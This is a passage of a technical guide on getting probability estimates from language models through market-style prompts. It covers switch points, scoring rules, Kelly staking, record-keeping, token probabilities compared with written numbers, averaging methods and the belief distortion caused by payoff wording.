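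Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured language models' attitudes to risk with gambles whose probabilities the prompt stated. In the basic task, the model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a sure amount, which varied from 5 to 15 tokens. They gave the model each choice 50 times.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5 tokens, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as perfect risk neutrality although the gamble is worth 10 on average. The half-token difference comes from the spacing of the list. A risk-neutral model chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens and is indifferent at 10, so if it always takes the sure amount at 10, its switch point is recorded as 9.5. Treating that as the price of a contract that pays 20 tokens would put the probability of heads on a fair coin at 0.475 instead of 0.5, an error that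 finer steps would reduce.

Other effects would distort a probability much more. When the prompt told Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3 to choose on behalf of a person, they valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at only about 8. At the same discount, a contract with a true probability of 0.50 would sell for 0.40. Larger sums also increased the discount. As the gamble's average value rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10 to 24 percent, and GPT-5.6's grew from zero to about 8 percent. A market-style prompt should therefore use small payoffs and should not ask the model to trade on a person's behalf. Including a few contracts on a fair coin among the real ones would show whether a model discounts risky payoffs in that prompt.

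#### When the model switches more than once

Suppose the model buys at 0.55, passes at 0.60, buys again at 0.65 and passes from 0.70 upward. No single probability fits these answers. With sampling switched on, though, some reversals are to be expected near the fair price, where buying and passing are almost equally good. The remedy is to repeat every prompt and look at the share of runs in which the model buys. These invented results come from ten runs per price:

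| Price | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model buys | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1, to such data and take the point where it crosses 50 percent. For the invented data, that point is 0.646. A rougher method gives almost the same answer without a computer. The model always buys at prices up to 0.50, so the sum starts at 0.525, halfway to the next price. Each higher price then adds its share of purchases times the step of 0.05. The sum is 0.525 + 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.645.

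Neither method helps if the model doesn't buy less often as the price rises. Mikaelson and colleagues discarded such curves, including one from the small model Qwen3-8B that would have shown the largest shift in that part of their study. They also presented each pair of options in both orders, because a model that simply favours option A would otherwise produce a false switch point or none at all. For Claude Opus 5, reversing the order moved the switch point by almost one token. Showing all eleven sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by about 1.5 tokens.

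A clean switch can also mislead if the model follows a rule of thumb instead of weighing probability against payoff. In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, the blogger kosti offered several older models a choice between two bets on a 1,024-sided die and forbade them to reason. One bet paid 50 if the die showed a prime number, and the other paid a varying amount b if it did not. A risk-neutral player with probability p for a prime is indifferent when 50p = (1 − p)b, so a switch at b implies p = b/(50 + b). The true probability is 172/1,024, or 0.168, so the switch should come when b is about 10. Claude Sonnet 4's switch implied a probability of around 0.0001, so it chose the more likely outcome even when that bet paid almost nothing. When asked directly for the probability, again without reasoning, all the models gave answers close to the true value.

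### Why a score is a collection of bets

The price and the list are more closely related than they look. Suppose a trader reports x, and an assistant then buys one contract for her at every price below x and none above it. If the assertion turns out false, she loses θ on each contract bought at price θ. If it turns out true, she has missed a profit of 1 − θ at each price above x. Adding up these losses evenly over all prices gives

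∫₀ˣ θ dθ = x²/2 if the assertion is false, and ∫ₓ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − x)²/2 if it is true.

This is half the Brier score, so a model that names 0.70 but believes 0.62 loses 0.0032 units under the random-price method and 0.0064 under the Brier score.

The prices need not be weighted evenly. At each price, a trader does best if the assistant acts on her true probability, so the total is proper with other weights too. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, established the converse. As Dimitriadis and colleagues restate it, every proper scoring rule, apart from some technical exceptions, is a weighted sum of the losses from such threshold decisions. The rule is strictly proper if every range of prices has some weight. If all the weight is on the price 0.5, the score only counts how often the forecaster was on the wrong side of 50 percent, so a report of 0.51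 does as well as one of 0.99.

With the weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1, the same integrals give the logarithmic score, which is −ln x if the assertion is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirmed the connection in a simulated betting game, where a simple average of forecasts fell short of an ideal forecaster by 0.0891 bits per round. Adding up the extra losses at all thresholds with this weight gave the same figure.

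Choosing a score therefore means choosing which bets matter. Levinstein argues that the right score for a person depends on the decisions she expects to make using her probabilities. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for giving probability zero to something that happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin."

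A list of prices in steps of 0.05 is fine for the Moon assertion, but it cannot distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.04. For a rare catastrophe, that difference could determine whether a precaution is worth its cost, so the list should include prices such as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03.

### Choosing a stake

Now suppose the prompt quotes a price q and asks the model how much it would stake on YES. A stake of s buys s/q contracts, and the expected profit is

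s(p − q)/q.

The expected profit from a stake s rises in proportion to s whenever the bettor's probability p is above the price q. A risk-neutral bettor should therefore stake as much as the rules allow, whether p is just above q or close to 1. If p is below q, she should stake nothing. Her stake shows only whether p is above or below q, as a single BUY or PASS would.

Charging a fee that rises with the stake can make the amount informative. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) have several models bet on their own forecasts, and each model pays a fee of c times the square of its wager, where c is a constant. If a model's expected gain per unit wagered is A, its best wager is A/(2c), which is proportional to A. For a YES contract with price q and estimated probability p, A is (p − q)/q, so a stake s would imply p = q(1 + 2cs).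 Luo and colleagues trained small networks to set the wagers from the models' internal states instead of asking the models to state them, so their results don't show that a prompted model would respond to such a fee correctly.

#### The Kelly stake

The best-known staking rule comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He imagined a gambler who receives advance news of results over an unreliable wire. Staking everything each time would maximize his expected capital, but he would eventually act on a wrong message and go broke. Kelly's gambler instead maximizes the long-run growth rate of his capital by maximizing its expected logarithm at each bet.

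Let the bankroll be 1 and the stake a fraction f of it. After buying at price q, the bettor has 1 + f(1 − q)/q if the assertion is true and 1 − f if it is false. She maximizes

p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p(1 − q)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(q + f(1 − q)), and solving for f gives

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

If the bettor's probability p is below the price q, she stakes nothing on YES. Solving the staking formula for p gives the implied probability, p = q + f(1 − q), where f is the fraction of the bankroll staked. A model that stakes a fifth of its bankroll at a price of 0.40 has an implied probability of 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.52.

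A stake can be converted back to a probability only if the model bets by Kelly's rule, and the prompt often gives it no reason to. Kelly's argument depends on reinvesting the winnings. In his example, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week, and who cannot reinvest what he wins, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. A model asked about a single contract is in a similar position unless the prompt describes a long series of bets or tells it to maximize the expected logarithm of its bankroll. With that instruction, the model needs a probability to compute the stake, so the researcher could have asked for the probability directly.

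Bettors who follow Kelly also tend to stake less than the formula prescribes. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the professional gambler Bill Benter reduced his stakes because his probabilities were only estimates. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount for the same reason. With a probability of 0.52 and a price of 0.40, it would stake 5 percent of its bankroll. A researcher who assumed full Kelly would infer a probability of 0.43 from that stake.

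Offering two prices in separate runs solves this problem if the scaling factor, k, stays the same. Then f(1 − q) = k(p − q), which falls in a straight line as the price, q, rises. Suppose a model stakes 9.17 percent of its bankroll on the Moon contract at 0.40 and 6 percent at 0.50. The values of f(1 − q) are 0.055 and 0.030, so the line reaches zero at a price of 0.62, the implied probability. This price is also more trustworthy than the stake's size, because even a cautious bettor should find some very small bet worth making when the price is below her probability. However, using the stakes to find where the line reaches zero is again a search for a switch point.

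#### How models stake in practice

Frontier models differ widely in how much they stake, even when their forecasts agree. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four of these models forecast all 104 matches. For each match, they prompted the models for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and for a virtual bet of up to $100. The models could search the web and find bookmakers' odds there. All four rated the same result most likely in 92 percent of the matches, and their Brier scores were nearly equal.

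| Model | Bets placed | Average stake | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −0.20 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | 0.54 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $61 | 0.85 |

Claude's negative correlation is not necessarily a mistake. A Kelly bettor stakes an eighth of her bankroll on an outsider she gives a 0.30 probability if the price is 0.20, but nothing on a favourite she gives a 0.80 probability if the price is also 0.80. Ding and colleagues found that Claude placed its larger bets on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. Those bets mostly lost money. A researcher who took larger stakes to mean higher probabilities would have been roughly right about Grok but would have got Claude's estimates backwards.

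#### Todasco's betting experiment

Todasco's pilot with LLMCoin, introduced in the first section, offers the most detailed evidence on stakes as a measure of confidence. He had GPT-5 generate 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime, and used code to verify the answers. Of the six models tested, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek R2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90 to 97 percent right, Claude 3 Haiku got 38 percent and the small Gemma 2 got 22 percent.

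Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted which answers would be correct. (Qwen replaced Kimi K2 Thinking, which repeatedly stalled in the betting runs.) They saw each question and a short description of each answering model without its name. Each run had four rounds of 25 questions, with 150 predictions per round and 600 in all. After each round, the predictor learned which answers had been correct. Each predictor completed three runs with betting and three without, so the three predictors made 5,400 predictions in each condition.

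The gain in accuracy from betting, 2.4 percentage points, has a p-value of .089, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9 percent of the time. The full breakdown by size of stake is as follows:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

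Todasco concludes that a bet shows how confident a model is, which a yes or no answer does not, though asking the model directly for its confidence might have worked just as well.

The rounds also complicate the comparison between small and large stakes. Accuracy in the betting runs rose from round to round, and so did the money available:

| Round | Correct without betting | Correct with betting | Average bankroll at start | Bankroll per bet |
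|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% | 1.0 million | 6,700 |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% | 1.5 million | 10,000 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 2.6 million | 17,300 |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% | 4.3 million | 28,700 |

If a predictor divided its bankroll equally among the 150 bets in each round, its stakes would not indicate which predictions in a round were safer. Yet its bets of about 6,700 coins would be right 75 percent of the time and its bets of about 28,700 coins 87 percent of the time. Part of the difference in accuracy between small and large stakes could therefore arise this way, but this cannot explain the 98.8 percent for the largest bets, which is well above the average for any round.

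The predictors may have based those bets mainly on which model was answering. A predictor that always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones, without reading the questions, would have been right 86 percent of the time. Predictors could learn this rule from the feedback, and in Todasco's logs they appear to bet against the weak models more often after seeing them fail. A large stake on a model that is right 95 percent of the time reflects justified confidence, but the predictor may not have judged the particular question at all.

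The stakes cannot be converted into probabilities with Kelly's formula either. At even odds, a bet of 40,000 from a bankroll of 1 million implies a probability of 0.52, but bets of that size or larger were right almost every time. No bet could exceed 100,000 coins, and all 150 bets in a round shared one bankroll, so even a predictor certain of every answer had to keep its average stake in the first round below 7,000. How much a model staked therefore depended on how many other good bets the round offered. In the first round of one run, Qwen staked one coin on each prediction.

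A cleaner test would put one bet in each conversation, with the same bankroll every time and no feedback. In separate runs, the model would answer a plain question about the probability of each of the same assertions, to show whether stakes predict outcomes better than stated probabilities do.

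## Recording the answers

A test like that produces hundreds of short replies, many of them only a number. A reply of 0.38 can't be interpreted a month later if nobody knows whether it was the price of a YES or a NO contract. The record below describes one run of the Moon template, with the last line changed so that the model gives the price of a NO contract. All its entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
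|---|---|
| Assertion and version | Moon walk, version 3: "Between 1 December 2026 and 31 December 2029 (UTC), at least one living person will stand on the surface of the Moon, outside any vehicle." |
| Full prompt | The whole template, word for word, ending "… to buy or to sell one NO contract? Reply with the price only." |
| Model and date | example-model-2026-10-15, on 1 December 2026 at 14:05 UTC |
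| Settings | Temperature 0.7, reasoning on, limit of 4,000 tokens, no web search |
| Session | New session with no earlier messages, run 3 of 5 |
| Raw reply | "A NO contract pays 1 unit, so my price is 0.38." |
| Parsed number | 0.38 |
| Side | NO |
| Price shown | None |
| Reasoning text | Saved in full, 412 words |
| Refusal or error | None |

The record should include the raw reply because software that extracts the number can pick the wrong one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a program that looked for a number after the label "Probability:" and, if it found none, took the first standalone number between 0 and 1. On the reply above, that fallback would return 1, which is the payoff. The fallback supplied only 331 of the paper's 19,604 scores, and leaving those out barely changed the results.

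The parsed number should stay as the model wrote it. The usual conversion, 1 minus the NO price, comes later and gives 0.62 here. It is valid only if the contract pays 1 unit and a void contract reverses all trades. It also assumes that the model priced the right side, which is not certain. In *Out of the (Black)Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025) reversed a confidence scale so that 0 meant certain and 1 meant unsure. This badly disrupted the written scores of OpenAI's older models but hardly moved the token probabilities of their answers. Researchers can find such mix-ups only if they have kept the side and the original number, not just the converted figure.

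### Three readings that can disagree

Besides having the model write a number, a researcher can get a figure between 0 and 1 for an assertion in two ways. She can ask whether the assertion is true, Yes or No, and read the token probabilities of the two answers. Or she can run the same prompt many times and record the fraction of replies that are Yes.

Suppose the model prices the Moon contract at 0.62. When asked for Yes or No without reasoning, it gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.72, "No" 0.08, and all other tokens 0.20. Researchers usually rescale the two answers to sum to 1, which gives Yes a probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. With reasoning, all 20 of 20 runs end in Yes, a share of 1.00.

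None of these figures is necessarily wrong. The written number is the probability the model states. The token probability measures how likely the model is to give a particular reply at that point in the text. These two can differ, since someone who thinks a Moon walk is 62 percent likely should always answer Yes if she must choose. The share of Yes answers measures how consistently the runs reach the same reply. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave heads in every sample when asked to flip a coin, which doesn't mean that either model would assign heads a probability of 100 percent.

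Without reasoning, the share of Yes answers across runs is only a noisy estimate of the token probability, and it depends on the temperature. If the token probability of Yes is 0.90, the share at temperature 1 approaches 0.90 as the runs accumulate. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1 and the share approaches 0.988.

For trading prompts, the estimate has to come from the switch point, which is the price at which the model stops buying. If the prompt offers a YES contract at 0.30, a model with an estimate of 0.62 should buy every time, so its token probability for "BUY" could be 0.99 even though its estimate for the assertion is much lower.

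Token probabilities also bring technical problems. A model may prefer one label regardless of its meaning, so *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) used the labels A and B and randomly chose which one meant "true" for each question. Some services list only the most probable tokens. *MoVa* (2025) used the top 20 and recorded a probability of exactly 1.0 whenever the opposite answer was missing from the list, although that answer's real probability was small but not zero.

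Many models don't provide token probabilities. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* posted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," where logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore used token probabilities for models that answer without reasoning first and written probabilities for reasoning models. Even when a reasoning model provides token probabilities, the probability of its final "Yes" is calculated after the reasoning has largely settled the answer, so it doesn't account for the chance that another line of reasoning would have ended in "No."

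### Which reading is better calibrated

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their written numbers than in their token probabilities. A likely reason, given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), is that this kind of training can damage the calibration of token probabilities. Newer results are less favourable to written numbers, but most concern a model's confidence in its own answer to a quiz question, and none of the studies below used a market-style prompt.

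Kim and Kang asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The written probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.433, compared with about 0.30 for the token probabilities of the same guesses. But the token figures depended heavily on the text before the guess, averaging 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the guess. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change of context reversed whether the written or the token probabilities were better calibrated.

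The context also changed how well the token probabilities separated right guesses from wrong ones. The standard measure is the chance that a right guess gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. For the token probabilities, it was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for the written numbers.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a single letter, much as it would answer Yes or No. Across four models that answered without reasoning, the same measure ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and from 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence the model wrote as a number.

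There is less evidence on repeated runs. Kim and Kang cite earlier work in which agreement among sampled answers was a better guide than written confidence. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, object that the spread of repeated answers is costly to measure, noisy and sensitive to temperature.

Token probabilities thus seem better at ranking answers when read in the right context, but neither they nor written estimates are reliably better calibrated. For a market-style prompt, the written price is the sensible default because every model can supply it and it is already on the contract's scale. Where token probabilities are available, they are worth saving as a second, separately labeled measurement.

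### Fresh sessions and the number of runs

Repeated runs help only if each one starts in a new session. In an ongoing conversation, the earlier price is still in the model's input, and the model may repeat it. Even one earlier token can affect the answer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label a news item A (positive) or B (negative) and then write its confidence. For the same item, the confidence was 0.034 higher on average when the randomly sampled label was A rather than B.

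The standard error is the typical distance between the average of n replies and the average of infinitely many. For independent runs it is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of single replies, so a standard error of e takes (s/e)² runs. If s is 0.10, a standard error of 0.05 takes 4 runs, 0.02 takes 25 and 0.01 takes 100. If the replies have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a session, five of them give a standard error of 0.077 instead of 0.045, and more replies cannot bring it below 0.071.

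In practice, s varies a lot. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran a forecasting system with web search five times per question, asking plainly for a probability. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts had an average standard deviation of 0.094, which fell to 0.030 when the model also kept structured notes on the evidence. A standard error of 0.02 would take 23 runs without the notes and 3 with them. The prompts showed the crowd's current forecast, so the spread may be larger without it.

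Counting Yes replies is much less efficient. With a Yes share of 0.62 over n runs, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / n), so reducing the error to 0.02 takes 589 runs.

Averaging more runs reduces noise but not bias. In *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), averaging the confidence from three replies lowered the calibration error of three small models only slightly, in one case from 0.378 to 0.360. If two wordings differ by less than the spread between runs, the difference could be chance.

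### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose five fresh runs of the Moon prompt give these prices. The log-odds of a price p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.847 | 2.944 | 0.921 |

Converting the average log-odds back to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−0.921)), gives 0.715. The difference comes almost entirely from the fifth run, since both methods give 0.60 without it.

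*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that advocates of log-odds averaging assume judgments are well calibrated and independent given the outcome. Several forecasters with separate evidence might nearly meet these assumptions, and their agreement would justify a more extreme estimate. Five runs of one model draw on the same training, so they are more like five noisy readings from one instrument.

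The plain average is also guaranteed, as Murphy shows, to have a Brier score no worse than the average score of the separate replies. If the Moon walk happens, the five prices above score 0.1325 on average, while their mean of 0.67 scores 0.1089. The gap of 0.0236 is the variance of the five prices. Log-odds averaging has no such guarantee, although it gave a small improvement in Murphy's tests.

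The plain average is therefore the better default for a contract like the Moon one. For rare events, though, the largest reply dominates it. The plain average of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 is 0.037, while log-odds averaging gives 0.010. Log-odds averaging suits someone who cares whether the model's estimate is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. A third option is the median, or middle reply, which a single stray answer has little effect on. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the median of five forecasts generally did better than a single forecast. The researcher should choose a method before seeing which one gives the better-looking result.

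### Round numbers, zeros and ones

Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 use few of the possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer test questions and state their confidence. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78 to 92 percent of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

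Rounding makes the standard error misleading. A model that writes 0.60 in all five runs has a standard error of zero, but its unrounded estimate, if it has one, could be 0.57 or 0.64. Where token probabilities are available, one remedy is to use the probabilities of all the possible digits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the digit after "0." and averages the ten digits by probability, counting a 6 as 0.65, the middle of its range. If a model writes 0.6 for an estimate of 0.60, this method overstates the estimate by 0.05.

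Changing the scale can also help. In every model Dai and Wang tested, confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, though the gain was sometimes small. A contract that pays 20 units and is priced in whole units would have the same scale, but Dai and Wang didn't test prices.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked for five possible probabilities with weights instead of a single probability. The share of answers at exactly 0 or 100 percent fell by 6.5 to 39 percentage points in 15 set-ups. But in most of them, the weighted average also moved less when the model received new evidence, so the format affected more than rounding.

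Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, and the usual solution is to clip them to a less extreme value. Murphy's system limits submitted forecasts to the range from 0.02 to 0.98. The choice of limit can change the result substantially. If four runs give 0.60 and one gives 1, averaging the log-odds yields 0.75 with a limit of 0.98 and 0.85 with a limit of 0.999. The plain average is 0.68 and needs no clipping. A lower limit of 0.02 would also erase the difference between a 0.003 and a 0.01 probability of a catastrophe. The record should therefore keep the original answers, and any clipping should happen during analysis.

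### Refusals and missing replies

Some runs produce no usable number because the model refuses, the response hits the length limit, the software can't parse the response, or the connection fails. Dropping these runs is harmless only if the missing answers would have resembled the others.

Suppose 12 of 20 runs give an average price of 0.50, and the other 8, which would have averaged 0.80, hit the length limit while still reasoning. The average of all 20 would have been 0.62, but the researcher sees 0.50. Without the missing prices, she can say only that the full average lies between 0.30 (if all eight were 0) and 0.70 (if all eight were 1). In Kim and Kang's worst case, one model similarly lost about a tenth of its replies on one dataset because its long answers often reached the 32-token limit before giving the probability.

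Replacing a missing answer with 0.5 creates a different bias. Murphy calculates that if four runs give 0.95 and a failed one counts as 0.5, the plain average drops by 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by about 4. The replacement can also distort a comparison. In an early test, the model Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast on 82.4 percent of market questions when it kept structured notes, but on only 6.2 percent without them. Because failed runs without notes counted as 0.5, the apparent benefit of the notes was partly due to a lower failure rate, and Murphy left the result out. The same rule could have little effect in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, where it applied to fewer than one reply in 1,000.

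Researchers can run the same prompt again after a failed connection but not after a refusal, because repeating the prompt until the model answers selects for runs in which it doesn't refuse. They should count refusals separately and set the rules for all missing replies before collecting any data, as Jhang did.

### What to publish

The complete file of records, including failed runs, is the most useful thing to publish, along with the code that turns raw replies into final estimates. If a company withdraws or changes a model, nobody can repeat the runs, but others can still check the parsing or try a different average. The accompanying text should give the number of runs per assertion, the averaging method, any clipping limits, and the share of missing replies beside each result.

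If the study uses token probabilities, Kim and Kang's checklist also includes the exact text before the answer, with any formatting the software adds around the prompt, and the method for combining the probabilities of several tokens. "We did not ask for confidence" does not describe the prompt well enough, because two of their prompts fit that description but led to opposite conclusions about which reading was better calibrated in 4 of the 20 combinations.

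## Testing whether the market wording changes the estimate

The wording of a prompt may change the probability a model gives. If a model prices the Moon contract at 0.55 but answers 0.62 to a plain question, the market wording has changed either its estimate or how it reports that estimate. To find out which, a researcher can vary only the wording and keep the model, assertion and evidence the same.

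### One change at a time

The comparison starts with a plain question and a market-style prompt that share the same date, assertion and settlement rule. The market-style prompt also gives the model a job, describes a payoff and asks for a different kind of number. Intermediate prompts separate the effects of these three changes.

| Prompt | Compare it with | Element that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question after "You trade contracts on whether statements are true" | Plain question | Trader role |
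| Trader role and contract described, but the model gives a probability | Trader role alone | Payoff |
| Trader role and contract described, and the model gives its fair price | Same contract, probability requested | Form of the reply |
| Contract pays $1,000 instead of 1 unit | Fair price for 1 unit | Amount of money |
| NO contract described before the YES contract | YES contract described first | Order |
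| Plain question plus "A Brier score will grade your answer" | Plain question | Scoring rule |

The most useful test is to describe the contract but still ask the model for a probability. If the estimate differs from the one given without the contract, the payoff has affected it. If the answer changes only when the model has to name a price, the change more likely comes from converting the probability into a price, for instance because the model is haggling or being cautious.

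Each version of the prompt needs its own fresh sessions, and asking for a probability and a price in the same reply is not a substitute. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) includes a trading prompt that asks for a probability and the limit prices of any orders together. The model gives both after reading the market wording, so neither can serve as the plain answer.

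For each assertion, the researcher subtracts the average plain probability from the average market price. The mean of these differences shows whether the market wording generally raises or lowers the estimates, but large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If the wording raises half of the estimates by 0.10 and lowers the other half by 0.10, the mean difference is zero. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the signs, is 0.10.

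It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. In an experiment on how far new evidence moves a model's stated probability, Jhang set 5 percentage points as the smallest effect of interest. One test changed only the introduction to the evidence, from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". This made the probabilities move less in 13 of 15 set-ups, by between 2.0 and 8.9 points. Changing a few words can thus have a reliable effect, though some of these effects were below the 5-point threshold.

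### Adding payoffs to the same evidence

Yamin and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design on six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They turned ten rows from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects ranging from loan defaults to wildfires, into short descriptions, giving 200 cases. For each case, the model answered the plain question five times. Then, in a fresh session, it read the same description followed by a decision to make, and gave both its choice and a probability.

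The decision came in eight versions. The model could

- pay for an intervention, or buy insurance;
- take a bookmaker's bet, or buy a contract from a trading desk;
- choose between a flat fee and a larger fee that depended on the event, or between selling an asset now and holding out for more;
- choose between two actions when the prompt gave only the relative cost of the two possible mistakes, or the relative reward for the two correct choices.

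Yamin and colleagues combined each version with five sets of payoffs, with break-even probabilities ranging from 0.091 to 0.909. They ran every combination twice, for a total of 16,000 decision prompts for each style of prompting.

None of these changes should affect the estimate, because the price of a contract doesn't change how likely a student is to drop out. The experiment measures "belief distortion", the absolute difference between the probability the model states with its decision and the average of its five plain answers.

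#### The noise floor

Some difference would remain even if the payoffs had no effect, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Let s₁ be the standard deviation of single answers to the decision prompt, and s₂ that of single answers to the plain question. The plain answers are averages of five, so their variance is s₂²/5. If the errors follow a bell curve and the payoffs do nothing, the average absolute difference is

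floor = √(2/π) × √(s₁² + s₂²/5).

The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute distance from zero. If both standard deviations are 0.10, the floor is 0.80 × √(0.010 + 0.002), or 0.087, so an average difference of 0.09 would not be a sign of distortion.

Suppose the average difference is 0.20. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so Yamin and colleagues subtract the squares and take the square root, which gives an excess distortion of √(0.20² − 0.087²) = 0.18. They treat this as a guide, not an exact correction. In this example, a wording that raised every estimate by exactly 0.18 would give an excess of 0.16.

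To estimate the standard deviations, they reran the same prompts and compared the answers. If two runs of a prompt differ by 0.113 on average, the standard deviation is about 0.10. Anyone repeating the experiment can also lower the floor by averaging several runs of the market prompt. Five runs on each side would reduce it from 0.087 to 0.050.

#### How far the estimates moved

The models' excess distortion was between 0.16 and 0.24 when they had to answer without reasoning, and between 0.10 and 0.27 when they reasoned step by step, with or without a worked example in the prompt. These effects are large, since a shift of 0.20 would move the Moon estimate from 0.62 to 0.42 or 0.82.

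However, the results pool all eight versions, so they do not isolate the effect of the market wording. An average of 0.20 could occur even if the trading contract barely moved the estimates and the insurance offer moved them a lot. Yamin and colleagues plan to release the model outputs, which would let anyone calculate the distortion for the bet and the contract separately.

Unlike the plain question, the decision prompts included payoffs and also required the model to choose an action in the same reply. The trading version quoted a price too, which might have pulled the estimate toward it. To check, a researcher could offer the Moon contract at 0.10 in some sessions and 0.90 in others, and ask for a probability each time. The template that asks for a single fair price avoids this problem because it doesn't quote one. A series of BUY or PASS offers has to quote prices, so a pull toward them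 could make the switch point less clear.

Larger models may be steadier. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics and science questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one incurred a stated penalty, and declining to answer earned 0. The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. This is compatible with the result from Yamin and colleagues, who compared payoffs with no payoffs, because the presence of a payoff could shift an estimate even if its size makes no difference. Confidence in one's own answer to a quiz question is also a different quantity from the probability of an outside event.

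#### What training repaired

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on example decision prompts. The target for each prompt was the model's own earlier plain estimate and the best action under that estimate. When the models gave short answers without reasoning, fine-tuning reduced excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12.

The improvement carried over well to unfamiliar wordings. Leaving a version of the decision out of training raised distortion by at most 0.02, even in a test where the models had seen neither bets nor trading contracts during training. Unfamiliar subjects were harder, doubling or tripling the distortion. Training the models to reason before answering helped the four smaller models, but for the largest Gemma and the largest Qwen, simply telling them to think step by step kept estimates about as stable as the training did.

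The training made the two answers agree by treating the plain answer as correct, so it cannot show that the plain answer was the better estimate.

### Tips, stakes and other incentives

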